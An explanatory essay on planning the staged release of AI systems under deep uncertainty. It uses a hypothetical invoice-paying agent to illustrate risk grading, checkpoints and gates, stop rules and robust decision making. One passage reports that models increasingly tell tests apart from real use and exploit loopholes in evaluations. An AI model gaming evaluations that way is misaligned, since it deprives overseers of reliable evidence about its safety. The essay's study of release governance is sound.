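# Planning the staged release of AI systems under deep uncertainty

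## What deep uncertainty means for a release plan

A staged release makes an AI system available in steps, each wider or more permissive than the last. The developer might start with its own staff, then add a few outside customers, and then open the system to everyone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the forms a staged release can take, and links the difficulty of choosing between them to uncertainty about what happens downstream. A release plan sets out the steps, the limits on each, and the grounds for moving from one to the next. It is hard to write because the developer usually doesn't know well who will use the system or what could go wrong, and the people with a stake in the release may disagree about how much harm would be too much.

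A hypothetical firm plans to sell small businesses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. This agent would pay invoices. A bakery, for example, would forward its bills from the flour mill and the electricity company, and the agent would check and pay each one. The firm does not know whether customers will let the agent pay unsupervised. If they insist on approving every payment, the product will save them little time and may not sell. The firm also does not know how often forged invoices will fool the agent. The two unknowns are linked, because owners who approve every payment will catch some of the forgeries, and the firm will learn less about what happens when the agent pays unsupervised.

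### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can calculate them. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn down, but it can calculate the likely losses across thousands of houses and treat them as a fixed cost. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes risk as the part of the unknown that people can calculate and control, and uncertainty as the rest.

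Deep uncertainty is a later and wider idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of how to plan over many decades, took the phrase from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy and gave it their own definition. Uncertainty counts as deep, on their account, if the experts are ignorant about at least one of these matters, or if the people who must decide are at odds over it:

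- the right models of how the parts of a system interact
- the probabilities to attach to the main variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

Knight's distinction concerns only the odds. The wider definition also covers a planner who has good odds within a wrong model of the world, and a group whose members agree on every forecast but want different things. Because this definition depends on agreement as much as knowledge, two people who are each confident can still face deep uncertainty if they disagree with each other.

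Marchau and colleagues grade uncertainty from level 1 to level 4, between the unreachable extremes of complete certainty and total ignorance, and call only level 4 "deep". Their example of level 2 is choosing a supermarket queue, and their example of level 3 is keeping an umbrella in the car. The invoice agent has unknowns at every level.

| Level | What the planner knows | An unknown about the invoice agent |
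|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan on | How many bills a long-standing supplier will send next month |
| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | What share of ordinary invoices the agent will misread |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Whether banks will allow, restrict or refuse payments by an agent |
| 4a | Many plausible futures, without probabilities | How forgers will change their methods once agents pay bills |
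| 4b | Only that they do not know | A harm that nobody has yet thought of |

*Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, presents an earlier version of the scale with five levels. The extra level describes planners who can rank the futures by likelihood but cannot assign them probabilities, as is common for product teams.

The grading keeps a planner from treating everything as equally uncertain. The firm can measure misreadings on a sample of old invoices in an afternoon, so an ordinary forecast will do for that part of the plan. For the level 4 items, Marchau and colleagues recommend preparing for several futures, watching which one arrives, and adapting, instead of predicting first and acting on the prediction. Lempert and colleagues built on this idea with robust decision making, a method for finding plans that do acceptably well across many plausible futures.

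### Unknown uses, unknown harms and disputed values

Each part of the definition has a counterpart in the release of an AI system. The missing model corresponds most closely to the market profile: who will use the system, for what, how much and at what price. The Channel Tunnel shows how a market profile can go wrong, even for a product with one obvious use. Marchau and colleagues recount that most of the studies forecasting passenger numbers left out the arrival of low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry operators would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still did not carry the forecast traffic. Better statistics on past crossings would not have helped much, because the model left out competitors' reactions. A general-purpose AI system is harder to forecast, since its users can apply it to tasks that its developer never considered. Even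 the makers of the invoice agent, who have small shopkeepers in mind, might find that the buyers are accountants who each run it for a hundred clients.

A system's risk profile covers what harms it can cause, how often, how badly and to whom. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do or how they will harm outsiders. Testing before release only partly reduces this uncertainty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that such testing had become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests failed to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.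 Those companies acted without a settled estimate of how likely that was.

A developer can know more about some harms than others. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, from cyberattacks and from loss of control, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. Sometimes the list of harms is also incomplete, and probability estimates cannot cover the harms missing from it. *AI under great uncertainty* (2021), which concerns governments' use of machine learning, uses the term "great uncertainty" for decisions in which the people deciding have not identified all the consequences or even all the options.

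Disagreement about values is the part of deep uncertainty that more testing is least likely to resolve. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6 and stagger access customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). A government responsible for national security and a company with customers waiting can see the same test results and still want different release speeds. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of model releases, makes the choice of values explicit. It compares a public release, which gives a new model to defenders and attackers at once, with an early release to defenders alone, and scores the options by the defenders' welfare. Someone who puts a high value on immediate public access could accept the study's game-theoretic model but reject its scoring.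 The same kind of disagreement can arise over the invoice agent. A shop owner might accept an occasional bad payment in return for free evenings, while the owner's bank might regard any payment to a forger as a failure.

### When experts will state a probability anyway

Suppose the firm asks five fraud specialists how often forged invoices will get past the agent in its first year, and each gives a figure when pressed. The uncertainty may then seem to have turned into plain risk.

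The risk analyst Roger Cooke thinks that much of what people call deep uncertainty could be handled this way. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, starts from a result that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Someone offered either $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup or $10,000 if the United States does will choose the bet they think more likely to pay out. If the person's choices over many such bets obey a few rules of consistency, exactly one set of probabilities fits them. On this account, anyone who chooses consistently already has a probability for forged invoices, and the analyst's job is to measure it. Cooke adds that those who cite Knight against him did not read far enough, since Knight went on to equate uncertainty with "subjective" probability. Cooke recommends defining the unknown quantity precisely, asking experts for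 their probabilities, and judging those experts by their measured performance.

Lempert and colleagues had given two reasons for doubt a decade earlier. Experts consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, so even careful interviews do not make a forecast of the distant future reliable. And when several parties have a stake, each tends to choose the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants. The first reason concerns forecasts over decades, so it is somewhat weaker for a question that a few months of payments could answer. The second applies over any period, and the firm's sales and fraud teams may well produce different numbers that each can defend.

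Savage's result is about consistency and does not make anyone's probabilities correct. Cooke says that the logic of partial belief does not tell people what to believe. He also acknowledges that people will keep assigning different probabilities unless they observe the same events and revise their beliefs together. A well-run stage of release could help the five specialists do both.

A system's behaviour can be deeply uncertain even when every expert has a number for it. If the five figures run from "hardly ever" to "every week", and none of the specialists has a record on comparable questions, the parties do not agree on the odds, and averaging the figures would only hide the disagreement. If specialists with good records give similar figures, the firm should use them, and calling the question deeply uncertain would be an excuse for not doing the sums. The shop owner and the bank might still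 disagree about what the figure means for the release.

Cooke points out that bets cannot measure a person's belief in an event that the person can easily bring about. Whether he cleans his own cellar next week, for example, would depend a good deal on the size of the prize. The share of customers who let the invoice agent pay unsupervised is partly an event of this kind, because the firm can raise it by making unsupervised payment the default. Cooke also distinguishes "shallow" uncertainty, which comes from undefined terms and careless wording. The firm can decide, before any customer sees the agent, whether a duplicate bill or a real invoice with a criminal's bank details on it counts as a forgery. Until it settles such questions, the specialists may be answering different ones.

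### Stages and gates

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes deployment, which puts a working system into use, from model release, which makes a trained model available for others to study, modify or build into their own products. "Release" can mean model release alone or both model release and deployment. Deployment can be internal, for the developer's own staff, or external, for customers or the public.

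A stage is a period of release with set limits on users, volume, capabilities and permitted actions. In the first stage, the invoice firm might admit a few dozen businesses, accept bills only from suppliers they already deal with, and require the owner to approve each payment. It could later relax any one of these limits and keep the others. A gate is the decision between two stages, when the developer chooses to widen the release, hold it where it is, narrow it, or withdraw the system.

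OpenAI used both devices in 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI also introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, as a gate before broader internal deployment of its Astra models. In September the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In the vocabulary of gates, this decision was a hold. The bar is an acceptance criterion, the level of risk or performance that a developer must show before passing a gate. Developers also need acceptance criteria in place before making a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

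A staged release widens access to one system, while iterative deployment releases a succession of systems, each shaped by what the developer learned from earlier releases. The invoice firm is staging if it lets more businesses use the same agent. If it studies a season of payments and then replaces the agent with one that is better at spotting forgeries, it is iterating. Many developers do both at once, and they then have to be careful with their evidence. A month without problems is some evidence about how the old agent will behave in wider use, but it is weaker evidence about the new agent, which may have lost a behavior that prevented problems.

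### Collingridge's dilemma

All staged release plans face a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify the change. Later they know, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could have altered it easily, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time people could see those effects, roads, jobs and much else depended on the car as it was.

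Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI policymakers, in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The firm releasing the invoice agent could face this problem within a year or two. Before launch, it can redesign the agent freely but knows little about forgeries. It will know far more once thousands of businesses have dismissed their bookkeepers and rely on the agent to pay their suppliers, but switching the agent off will then cause harm too.

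Collingridge thought better prediction would not solve the problem. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly, and that discovering and undoing it takes little money or effort. Genus and Stirling list other remedies from his work, including keeping options open and managing entrenchment, the process by which other things come to depend on a technology. A staged release follows the same advice by letting some of the consequences appear while few people depend on the system.

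In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), the philosopher Marvin Croy points out a gap in Collingridge's argument. Being able to correct a decision costs money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on that ability. To do so, the developer must predict how frequent and how serious the mistakes will be, and Collingridge had ruled out that kind of prediction. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. He concludes that developers usually know enough to predict something.

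The invoice firm can partly answer this objection by setting low caps on each payment and on each day's total. The caps limit what a business can lose to forgers, and the firm can set them without forecasting forgery. But they also exclude customers with larger bills. To judge whether the protection is worth the lost sales, the firm needs at least a rough idea of who those customers are and what they would pay for.

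## Plans built to test their own assumptions

The maker of the invoice agent could turn its rough idea of its customers into a forecast, such as 5,000 small businesses paying $50 a month, and judge the launch by how close the results came. Or it could treat these figures as guesses and design the launch to find out which of them are wrong. The second approach is a learning-oriented plan, which is judged by how cheaply it tests the firm's assumptions.

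*Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work* (Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan, 2008) says that success in conventional planning means delivering numbers close to the forecast, while success in a plan built for discovery means getting the most useful learning for the least money. Forecasts work well enough for a firm that has done the same thing many times. A bakery chain opening its fortieth shop can base its forecast on the accounts of the other thirty-nine, so if the new shop falls short, its manager probably has something to explain. The invoice firm has no such accounts, so a shortfall might only mean that the original guess was wrong. Punishing people for missing a guess gives them a reason to hide what they have learned.

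In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the management scholar Rita McGrath describes a team that wins funding with a hundred-slide presentation, then discovers two or three months later that the market isn't what it thought. By then it has a huge commitment to live up to. Giving the team more freedom may not help. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategic Innovation and the Science of Learning* observes that even companies that let experimental ventures hire and organise differently often keep them under the usual system of budgets and performance reviews.

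### Working back from the required profit

McGrath and Ian MacMillan developed discovery-driven planning for ventures of this kind. *Discovery-Driven Planning* (1995) opens with experienced companies that lost heavily in unfamiliar territory. Disney's European theme park had lost more than $1 billion by 1994, and Federal Express lost $600 million on a fax product called Zapmail. The paper's worked example is Kao, a Japanese soap company that went into floppy disks, removable disks then used to store computer files. Selling soap would have taught Kao little about how many disks the computer trade would buy or at what price, so much of its plan had to rest on assumptions.

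In McGrath and MacMillan's method, the planner first decides what profit would make the venture worthwhile, then works back to the sales it would need and the costs it could afford. Planners usually do the reverse, starting with expected sales and subtracting costs to arrive at a profit. For Kao, the method meant working out what the disk business would have to achieve before asking whether a soap company could achieve it. The innovation scholar Clayton Christensen gave a reason for this order in a passage reproduced in Rita McGrath's *Professor Clay Christensen endorses DDP in January 2008 HBR* (2008). Teams know how good their numbers must look to win funding, and they revise their assumptions until the forecast shows those numbers. If everyone starts from the minimum acceptable result, they can argue instead about whether the assumptions behind it are believable.

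Leavy (2009), in *Tools for planning new strategic growth initiatives*, works through an example from McGrath and MacMillan's later book, a proposed shop for old-fashioned toys in Sacramento. The owner wants a profit of $250,000 a year. If half of each sale is profit, the shop must sell $500,000 worth of toys, or 20,000 toys at $25 each. At two toys per customer, it needs 10,000 buyers. If they all come in the eight weeks before the holidays, and one visitor in five buys something, nearly 900 people must walk into a fairly small shop every day. The area has about 60,000 children under nine, so the shop would have to sell one toy a year for every three children. None of these figures is reliable, but the calculation casts doubt on the project before the owner has spent any money on it.

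The invoice firm can do the same with invented but plausible figures. Suppose it needs a profit of $600,000 a year and expects to keep a fifth of its revenue as profit. It must then take in $3 million and spend no more than $2.4 million. At $600 a year per customer, it needs 5,000 customers. If each receives 40 bills a month, the agent will make 2.4 million payments a year, and the firm can spend at most $1 on each.

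The planner then benchmarks these figures against what the nearest competitors already achieve. Leavy notes that the useful measures differ by trade (sales per square foot in retailing, for example) and that a planner should separate the standards a venture has to meet from those it has to beat. The agent's price comes to $1.25 a bill, which the firm can compare with what a bookkeeper charges for the same work.

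The planner then specifies the operations the venture needs. MacMillan suggests following customers from when they first hear of a product to when they need help with it, because each step involves a cost or a piece of equipment. If one payment in a thousand leads to a telephone call, the invoice firm will have to answer 2,400 calls a year. An income statement that leaves out the cost of those calls will overstate the firm's profit.

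By this point the plan contains dozens of guesses. The planner lists each one and ties it to a checkpoint, an event that will show whether the guess is right. A checkpoint can be a market survey, a prototype or a trial with a few customers. Leavy says that charting the checkpoints helps a team see which cheap ones it could run earlier. Leavy also recommends holding reviews when the team has learned enough or faces a large decision, rather than on fixed dates. At a review the firm can stop the project, change its direction, put it on hold or speed it up.

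These plans tie funding to the checkpoints. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, MacMillan advises investing very little at first, so that the firm can afford to be wrong, and more as it gains confidence in its assumptions. Leavy compares each payment to buying an option, since the firm gains the right to continue but not the duty. In a staged release, the number of people the system can affect should also be tied to the checkpoints. A checkpoint at which the developer decides who gets access is also a gate.

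### Assumptions that carry the plan

Unlike discovery-driven planning, which builds a plan from nothing, assumption-based planning starts with an existing plan and looks for the beliefs on which it depends. RAND, an American research institute, developed the method mainly for the US Army's medium- and long-term planning, according to its *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. RAND's summary of *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making, or whose failure they did not foresee.

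Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* divides the work into five steps. The planner first finds the load-bearing assumptions, those whose failure would force the plan to change. The planner then asks which of them are vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event could make them false within the life of the plan. The invoice agent depends on businesses continuing to receive bills, which is a load-bearing assumption but not a vulnerable one, because nothing is likely to end that next year. The firm's belief that bakeries will sign up before hardware shops could easily prove false, but the plan would hardly change. The planner concentrates on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, such as the belief that banks will accept payments made by an agent.

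The remaining steps deal with those assumptions. A signpost is an observable sign, named in advance, that an assumption is failing. For example, it might be the first time a bank blocks a customer's payments because an agent made them. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, such as agreeing with the banks on a way to label an agent's payments. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. The firm could build a version of the agent that prepares each payment but leaves the owner to send it, which would still be useful to customers if the banks refused payments made by agents.

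Shaping actions can spoil a test of the assumption they influence. Since the firm can raise the share of unsupervised payments through its default setting, it would learn more about owners' trust in the agent by asking new customers to choose whether to supervise payments before it sets a default.

Dewar explains that the method requires its users to face their uncertainties "explicitly and honestly" rather than estimate how likely a plan is to succeed. They need only judge whether an event is plausible, which makes the method suitable for deep uncertainty. It is weaker against harms that nobody has thought of, because a planner cannot name an assumption about them. *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* (Pich, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) offers a partial remedy by advising project teams to record even vague suspicions, such as a feeling that regulation could matter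 in some way not yet clear, because these show where surprises may come from.

### An assumption list for the invoice agent

A developer releasing an AI system makes assumptions about the system's market profile and its risk profile, and different departments may keep these in separate documents. The list below puts them side by side, with invented figures.

| Market assumption | Risk assumption | Checkpoint or signpost |
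|---|---|---|
| Half of owners will let the agent pay unsupervised within three months | Owners who approve payments catch most forgeries that the agent misses | A trial with a few dozen businesses, in which the firm sends harmless fake bills with the owners' consent |
| A typical customer receives 40 bills a month | Nearly all of those bills come from suppliers the customer already knows | A count of bills and suppliers from the same trial |
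| Owners will pay $50 a month even with a low cap on each payment | A customer can survive the loss of the largest payment that the cap allows | Interviews and a price test before the trial |
| Banks will not offer a free rival within two years | Forgers will not design bills to fool this agent within a year | A bank announces a pilot; several customers receive forgeries with the same new trick |
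| Small businesses are the main buyers | Forgeries and misreadings are the only errors that cause serious loss | An accountant signs up for a hundred clients; a complaint fits no existing category |

In the first row, the market assumption can weaken the protection described in the risk assumption. If half of the owners stop approving payments, those owners also stop catching forgeries. A sales team that saw only the left-hand column would report a success just when the firm most needed to recheck the forgery figures. In the third row, a higher cap would please customers but raise the loss each could suffer. The firm therefore has to review each pair of assumptions together.

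### Losses that fall on other people

McGrath and MacMillan designed their method to limit a company's own losses. In the interview, they advise firms to avoid "failing expensively", by which they mainly mean expensively for the firm. This focus can mislead a developer whose mistakes harm other people.

Suppose one payment in 10,000 goes to a forger and the average loss is $1,500. At the planned volume, forgers will take 240 payments and $360,000 a year. If the firm promises to refund its customers, the refunds will make up 15 per cent of its allowable costs, and the forgery assumption will be near the top of anyone's checklist. If the contract leaves the loss with the customer, the $360,000 won't appear in the firm's income statement, though the forgers will take just as much. The flour mill that was expecting the money may also have to wait for it, even though it never agreed to take part.

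The same difficulty affects the choice of checkpoints. By letting a hundred shops run the agent unsupervised for a month, the firm could learn about forgery at little expense to itself, because the shops would bear most of the losses.

MacMillan does consider other people when he discusses ending a project. He recommends planning the exit before starting, and not starting if leaving would do great harm to customers, distributors, suppliers or employees. That rule applies to customers who dismiss their bookkeepers and come to depend on the agent. But it covers only the damage done by stopping, so it doesn't address the forgeries, which do damage while the service is running.

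A developer can repair much of this within the method. IdeaScale's *discovering perfectly predictable mistakes before you make them*, an account of discovery-driven planning written in the voice of its originators, lets a plan define success as social impact or a change in behaviour instead of profit. The invoice firm could therefore do a second calculation starting from a limit on harm. If it decided that forgers should get no more than 24 payments a year at full scale, the agent and its safeguards together could let through only one forged payment in 100,000. The firm could compare that rate with the record of human bookkeepers, as the toy seller compared his sales with the number of children in Sacramento. If the rate looked out of reach, the plan would fail at this stage, before anyone had lost money.

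The arithmetic does not determine who should choose the limit. Shop owners and their banks may disagree about it, and a supplier who bears some of the loss may have no say.

### Instructions, learning and rival attempts

A checklist presupposes that the planner knows roughly what to ask. Pich and colleagues examine what a project team should do when it knows less than that. They describe a project as a choice of activities, *A*, in a world whose starting state is ω. A causal model, *M*, gives the state that results, and the team wants the activities with the highest payoff:

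A* = argmax Π(M(ω, A), A)

If the team knows every important influence and how its actions will work, it can solve this problem in advance, at least approximately. If it cannot tell which of several known events will occur, it can write a policy, π, that assigns an action A to each signal *y* it might receive, so that A = π(y). Pich and colleagues call both cases instructionism, because the team follows instructions it wrote beforehand, even if those instructions have many branches. Their example is a cruise ship built at St Nazaire, where the work was complicated but the builders had mastered the plan and could rule out almost all major risks.

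Instructions fail when the team's model of the world leaves out something important. At Ladera Ranch, a construction project in southern California, the team could plan for wet or dry soil, but it sometimes found prehistoric ruins or a rare species, which completely changed the work. It then had to learn, which in this framework means changing its model of the project and drawing up a new plan, not just triggering a prepared response. This kind of learning takes spare time and the authority to change targets. Ladera Ranch also relied on subcontractors who trusted the managers enough to act before a formal contract was ready.

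Selectionism means running several attempts and keeping whichever turns out best. Pich and colleagues give as examples NASA's development of the lunar module and the Japanese electronics companies that launched many products in the early 1990s to see which would sell. The team doesn't need to understand why the best attempt succeeded, which helps when so many factors interact that nobody can work out the best design.

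A single attempt, adjusted as the team learns, suits a project where parallel attempts are expensive and the result can wait. Parallel attempts suit an urgent project where learning is slow or difficult. Teams can also combine the two by letting rival projects share what they find. Pich and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had precise rules for choosing between these approaches.

The firm can use all three approaches when it releases the invoice agent. It can write instructions for a misread total, because it knows that misreadings will happen and what to do about them. It will have to learn when forgers change their methods. It might test three designs of the approval screen at once, since nobody can easily predict which one will keep busy owners attentive.

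Selectionism, or trying several versions and keeping the best, needs particular care when outsiders can be hurt. Customers bear the losses from all three versions, even though the firm keeps only the best one. If one screen leads owners to approve forged bills without reading them, the firm doesn't recover their money by dropping that screen later. It is therefore safest to test rival versions with fake bills, or with caps so low that the worst version can do little damage.

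### Evidence from start-ups

Much of the support for discovery-driven planning comes from cases its inventors chose. McGrath keeps a "flops file" of projects that each lost their parent company at least $50 million, and MacMillan names Air Products, an industrial gas company, as the method's most successful user. Because the file contains only failures, readers can't tell from it how often conventional planning fails, and Air Products might have thrived without the method.

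There is better evidence for one ingredient, stating assumptions and testing them. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials with 759 firms in total, held in Milan in 2016 and 2017, Turin in 2018 and London in 2019. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (Camuffo, Cordova and colleagues, 2020) had already reported the first trial, with 116 Italian start-ups. In each trial, all firms had the same number of sessions on the same tools, including interviews, surveys and experiments. A random half learned to set out a theory of why their business should work, derive hypotheses from it and test them, while the other half used the tools as they liked. The trials therefore measured how much testing stated hypotheses adds to the effect of gathering data.

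A London entrepreneur who sold consumer electronics believed his customers cared about solving a problem, not technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. These cards sold much better than the ones he advertised as usual, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

Researchers interviewed the firms by telephone about every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine months in London. Overall, 34 per cent of the firms ended their projects. Firms trained to test hypotheses were 9.8 percentage points more likely to do so, and they stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier. In the first trial, the trained firms also made more radical changes to their product or customers, but this result did not recur in the later trials. Across all four trials, the trained firms were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one such change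 and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two.

Trained firms also earned about €7,000 more on average. This estimate is less reliable, because many firms earned nothing, one earned almost €1.5 million, and only the Turin trial found a clear difference on its own. The finding that trained firms ended more projects is more reliable, but its meaning depends on whether those projects deserved to end. Camuffo and colleagues treat the additional endings as a benefit because they free money and time for better ideas, but nobody can observe what the abandoned businesses would have become. The trials also did not measure harm to customers. They support the view that planners who write down their assumptions will act on bad news about their own prospects, but they don't show that a developer would act on bad news about other people's losses.

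Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, compared planning, trial-and-error learning and parallel attempts across 58 start-ups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was enough where a venture was simple and held few surprises. Trial-and-error learning had the highest potential where unforeseeable uncertainty was high. Where complexity was also high, parallel attempts did better, provided the firm could delay choosing between them until it saw their true performance in the market. The study did not assign firms to approaches at random, so abler founders may have picked more suitable methods, and 58 firms is a small sample for so many combinations. The timing condition is still a useful warning for the invoice firm. If it picks a winner after a month, before forgers have taken an interest, it may choose the best-selling version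 even if that version is the worst at resisting forgery.

### Projects that nobody ends

Releasing funds at checkpoints saves money only if the firm sometimes withholds them. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubt that firms will withhold funds from open-ended projects. Their subject is real options theory, which treats an early investment as buying the right to invest more later. Unlike a financial option, a project usually has no expiry date and no market price beyond its owner's influence, and its managers keep finding new things to do with it.

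Adner and Levinthal call the resulting problem the "impossibility of proving failure". A successful trial shows that a product can work somewhere, but an unsuccessful one shows only that it did not work with this design, in this market and by this date. If forged bills fool the invoice agent, its designers can say that the next version will catch them. If bakeries don't want it, the designers can say that accountants might. Each reply may be reasonable, and a firm could keep accepting them for years. The people running a project also have more to lose from its end than executives who oversee many projects. At one technology company that Adner and Levinthal describe, managers used the name "death row" for projects that the company had agreed to end but that kept surviving.

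Before starting a project, a firm can write down the conditions for abandoning it. Adner and Levinthal accept that milestones, strict deadlines and a fixed target market make a project easier to stop, at least when the project team reports to someone above it. They add that a team held to its first target may have to discard something valuable it found along the way. They doubt that a whole firm can commit itself to ignoring new information the way it can commit one of its teams.

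*Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) objects that conditions for stopping written at the start reflect only what the firm knew then, and that the firm may later learn they were mistaken. It lists other practices that help organisations to stop, including public limits on spending, regular evaluation and having someone who did not begin the project judge it. *Real options and real tradeoffs* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) replies that these critics treat abandonment as a matter of implementation and so overlook the trade-off between stopping efficiently and making use of discoveries.

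That trade-off differs between the two columns of the invoice firm's list. If the firm promised to close the project unless 500 bakeries signed up, it might give up a good business with accountants, and no one outside the firm would benefit. It can reasonably revise a market target when it learns something new. The limit on forged payments, however, protects customers. If the team could revise that limit after a bad month, it could keep the agent running while it worked on the next version, and customers could keep losing money. The firm therefore has good reason to fix the limit before launch, in a stop rule that halts the release when losses pass it. After a halt, the designers can keep improving the agent with fake bills and bring it back to customers if it passes the checkpoint that the old version failed.

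## Choosing a plan that holds up across many futures

Once the invoice firm has listed its assumptions, it must choose a release plan. It could open the agent to every customer at once, make owners approve every payment for the first year, or start with a few dozen businesses and widen access as long as forgeries stay rare. The usual method in decision analysis is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of a plan by its probability, add up the results, and pick the plan with the highest total. But if the firm's specialists disagree about how quickly forgers will adapt, they may calculate different totals and choose different plans.

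Marchau and colleagues call such methods "agree-on-assumptions" because the parties must agree on the probabilities before they can rank the plans. Robust decision making starts from the plans instead, so parties who disagree about the forecast may still agree on a plan. Analysts use a computer model to find the conditions in which each plan fails, then ask the parties whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about.

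The method grew out of a dispute at RAND over combat simulations. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged RAND's modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to give insight, not predictions. Marchau and colleagues think the sceptics should have asked instead whether the models could help the British decide which forces to send.

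### Robust decision making step by step

The analysts begin by listing the uncertainties outside the planner's control, the options, a model that connects options to results, and the measures of success. For the invoice agent, the uncertainties include how quickly forgers adapt and how many owners let the agent pay unsupervised. The options include the number of customers and the cap on each payment. The model could be a spreadsheet that calculates payments, losses and profit from these. The firm might measure success as its own profit minus what its customers lose to forgers.

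The analysts then run every plan through every future. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertainties, such as forgers who adapt in four months and 60 per cent of owners who stop checking payments. They often compare the results by regret, which is the gap between what a plan achieves in a future and what the best plan on the list would achieve in the same future. If u(i, j) is the value of plan i in future j, and k runs over all the plans, then:

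regret(i, j) = maxₖ u(k, j) − u(i, j)

A real analysis uses hundreds or thousands of futures. The table below has only four, with invented results in thousands of dollars and regrets in brackets.

| Future | Open launch | Supervised launch | Staged launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow forgers, trusting owners | 900 (0) | 200 (700) | 600 (300) |
| Slow forgers, wary owners | 300 (0) | 250 (50) | 250 (50) |
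| Quick forgers, trusting owners | −600 (750) | 100 (50) | 150 (0) |
| Quick forgers, wary owners | 0 (200) | 200 (0) | 50 (150) |
| Largest regret | 750 | 700 | 300 |

Regret helps distinguish a bad plan from bad luck. The supervised launch earns only $100,000 if forgers are quick and owners trusting, but its regret is small because no other plan does much better in that case. One common rule, named after Leonard Savage, is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, which here is the staged launch. The result depends on which plans the firm includes. Without the staged launch, the other two would tie, each with a maximum regret of 700.

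Patterns across hundreds of futures are too hard to find by reading a table, so analysts use scenario discovery, in which a statistical algorithm searches the results for a short description of the futures where a plan fails. Suppose the staged launch misses its target in 90 of 500 futures, and in 75 of those failures, forgers adapt within six months and more than half of owners stop approving payments. The firm can then prepare for that combination instead of studying 90 separate failures. A description with six conditions might fit the failures more exactly, but managers would find it harder to use.

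Even rough probabilities can help at this point. Based on the figures in the table, if owners are trusting, the open and staged launches are equally good when the chance of quick forgers is about 29 per cent. Specialists whose estimates run from 40 to 80 per cent don't have to settle on a number, because the staged launch is better throughout that range.

Finally, the analysts amend the plan and test it again. The firm might add a rule that automatically lowers the payment cap once half of owners have stopped approving payments. It would then run the amended plan through all 500 futures, because a lower cap could prevent the 75 failures but cause new ones by driving away customers with large bills.

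Marchau and colleagues describe an early use of the method to compare four climate policy options: a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts used a search program to choose 1,611 futures that were as varied as possible but consistent with economic history since 1950. Across these futures, projected emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten. The tax alone did best where new technology spread easily or climate damage was low, but only slightly better than the combination, which did best elsewhere. The analysts then ran a computer search over the inputs they had not yet examined and found no plausible future that would overturn this conclusion.

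### Mapping the later moves

An amended plan often includes a change of course, such as the automatic cut in the payment cap. Marjolijn Haasnoot and other water researchers developed a method for planning a whole sequence of such changes, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. The planner works out the tipping point of each action, the conditions in which it stops meeting its target, and then draws something like a metro map. Each line is an action, each interchange is a chance to switch to another action, and each line ends at the action's tipping point.

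Marchau and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented Dutch river, the Waas, which is sometimes too shallow for ships. The planners' target is to keep closures to shipping below 2 per cent of the year, or about seven days. They test four actions in 30 futures, with ten simulated weather records for each of three climate assumptions. Using medium-sized ships stops being enough almost immediately, by 2004. Small-scale dredging usually works until after 2100, but only until about 2082 under the most severe climate assumption. Using small ships works all century in every case, as does large-scale dredging.

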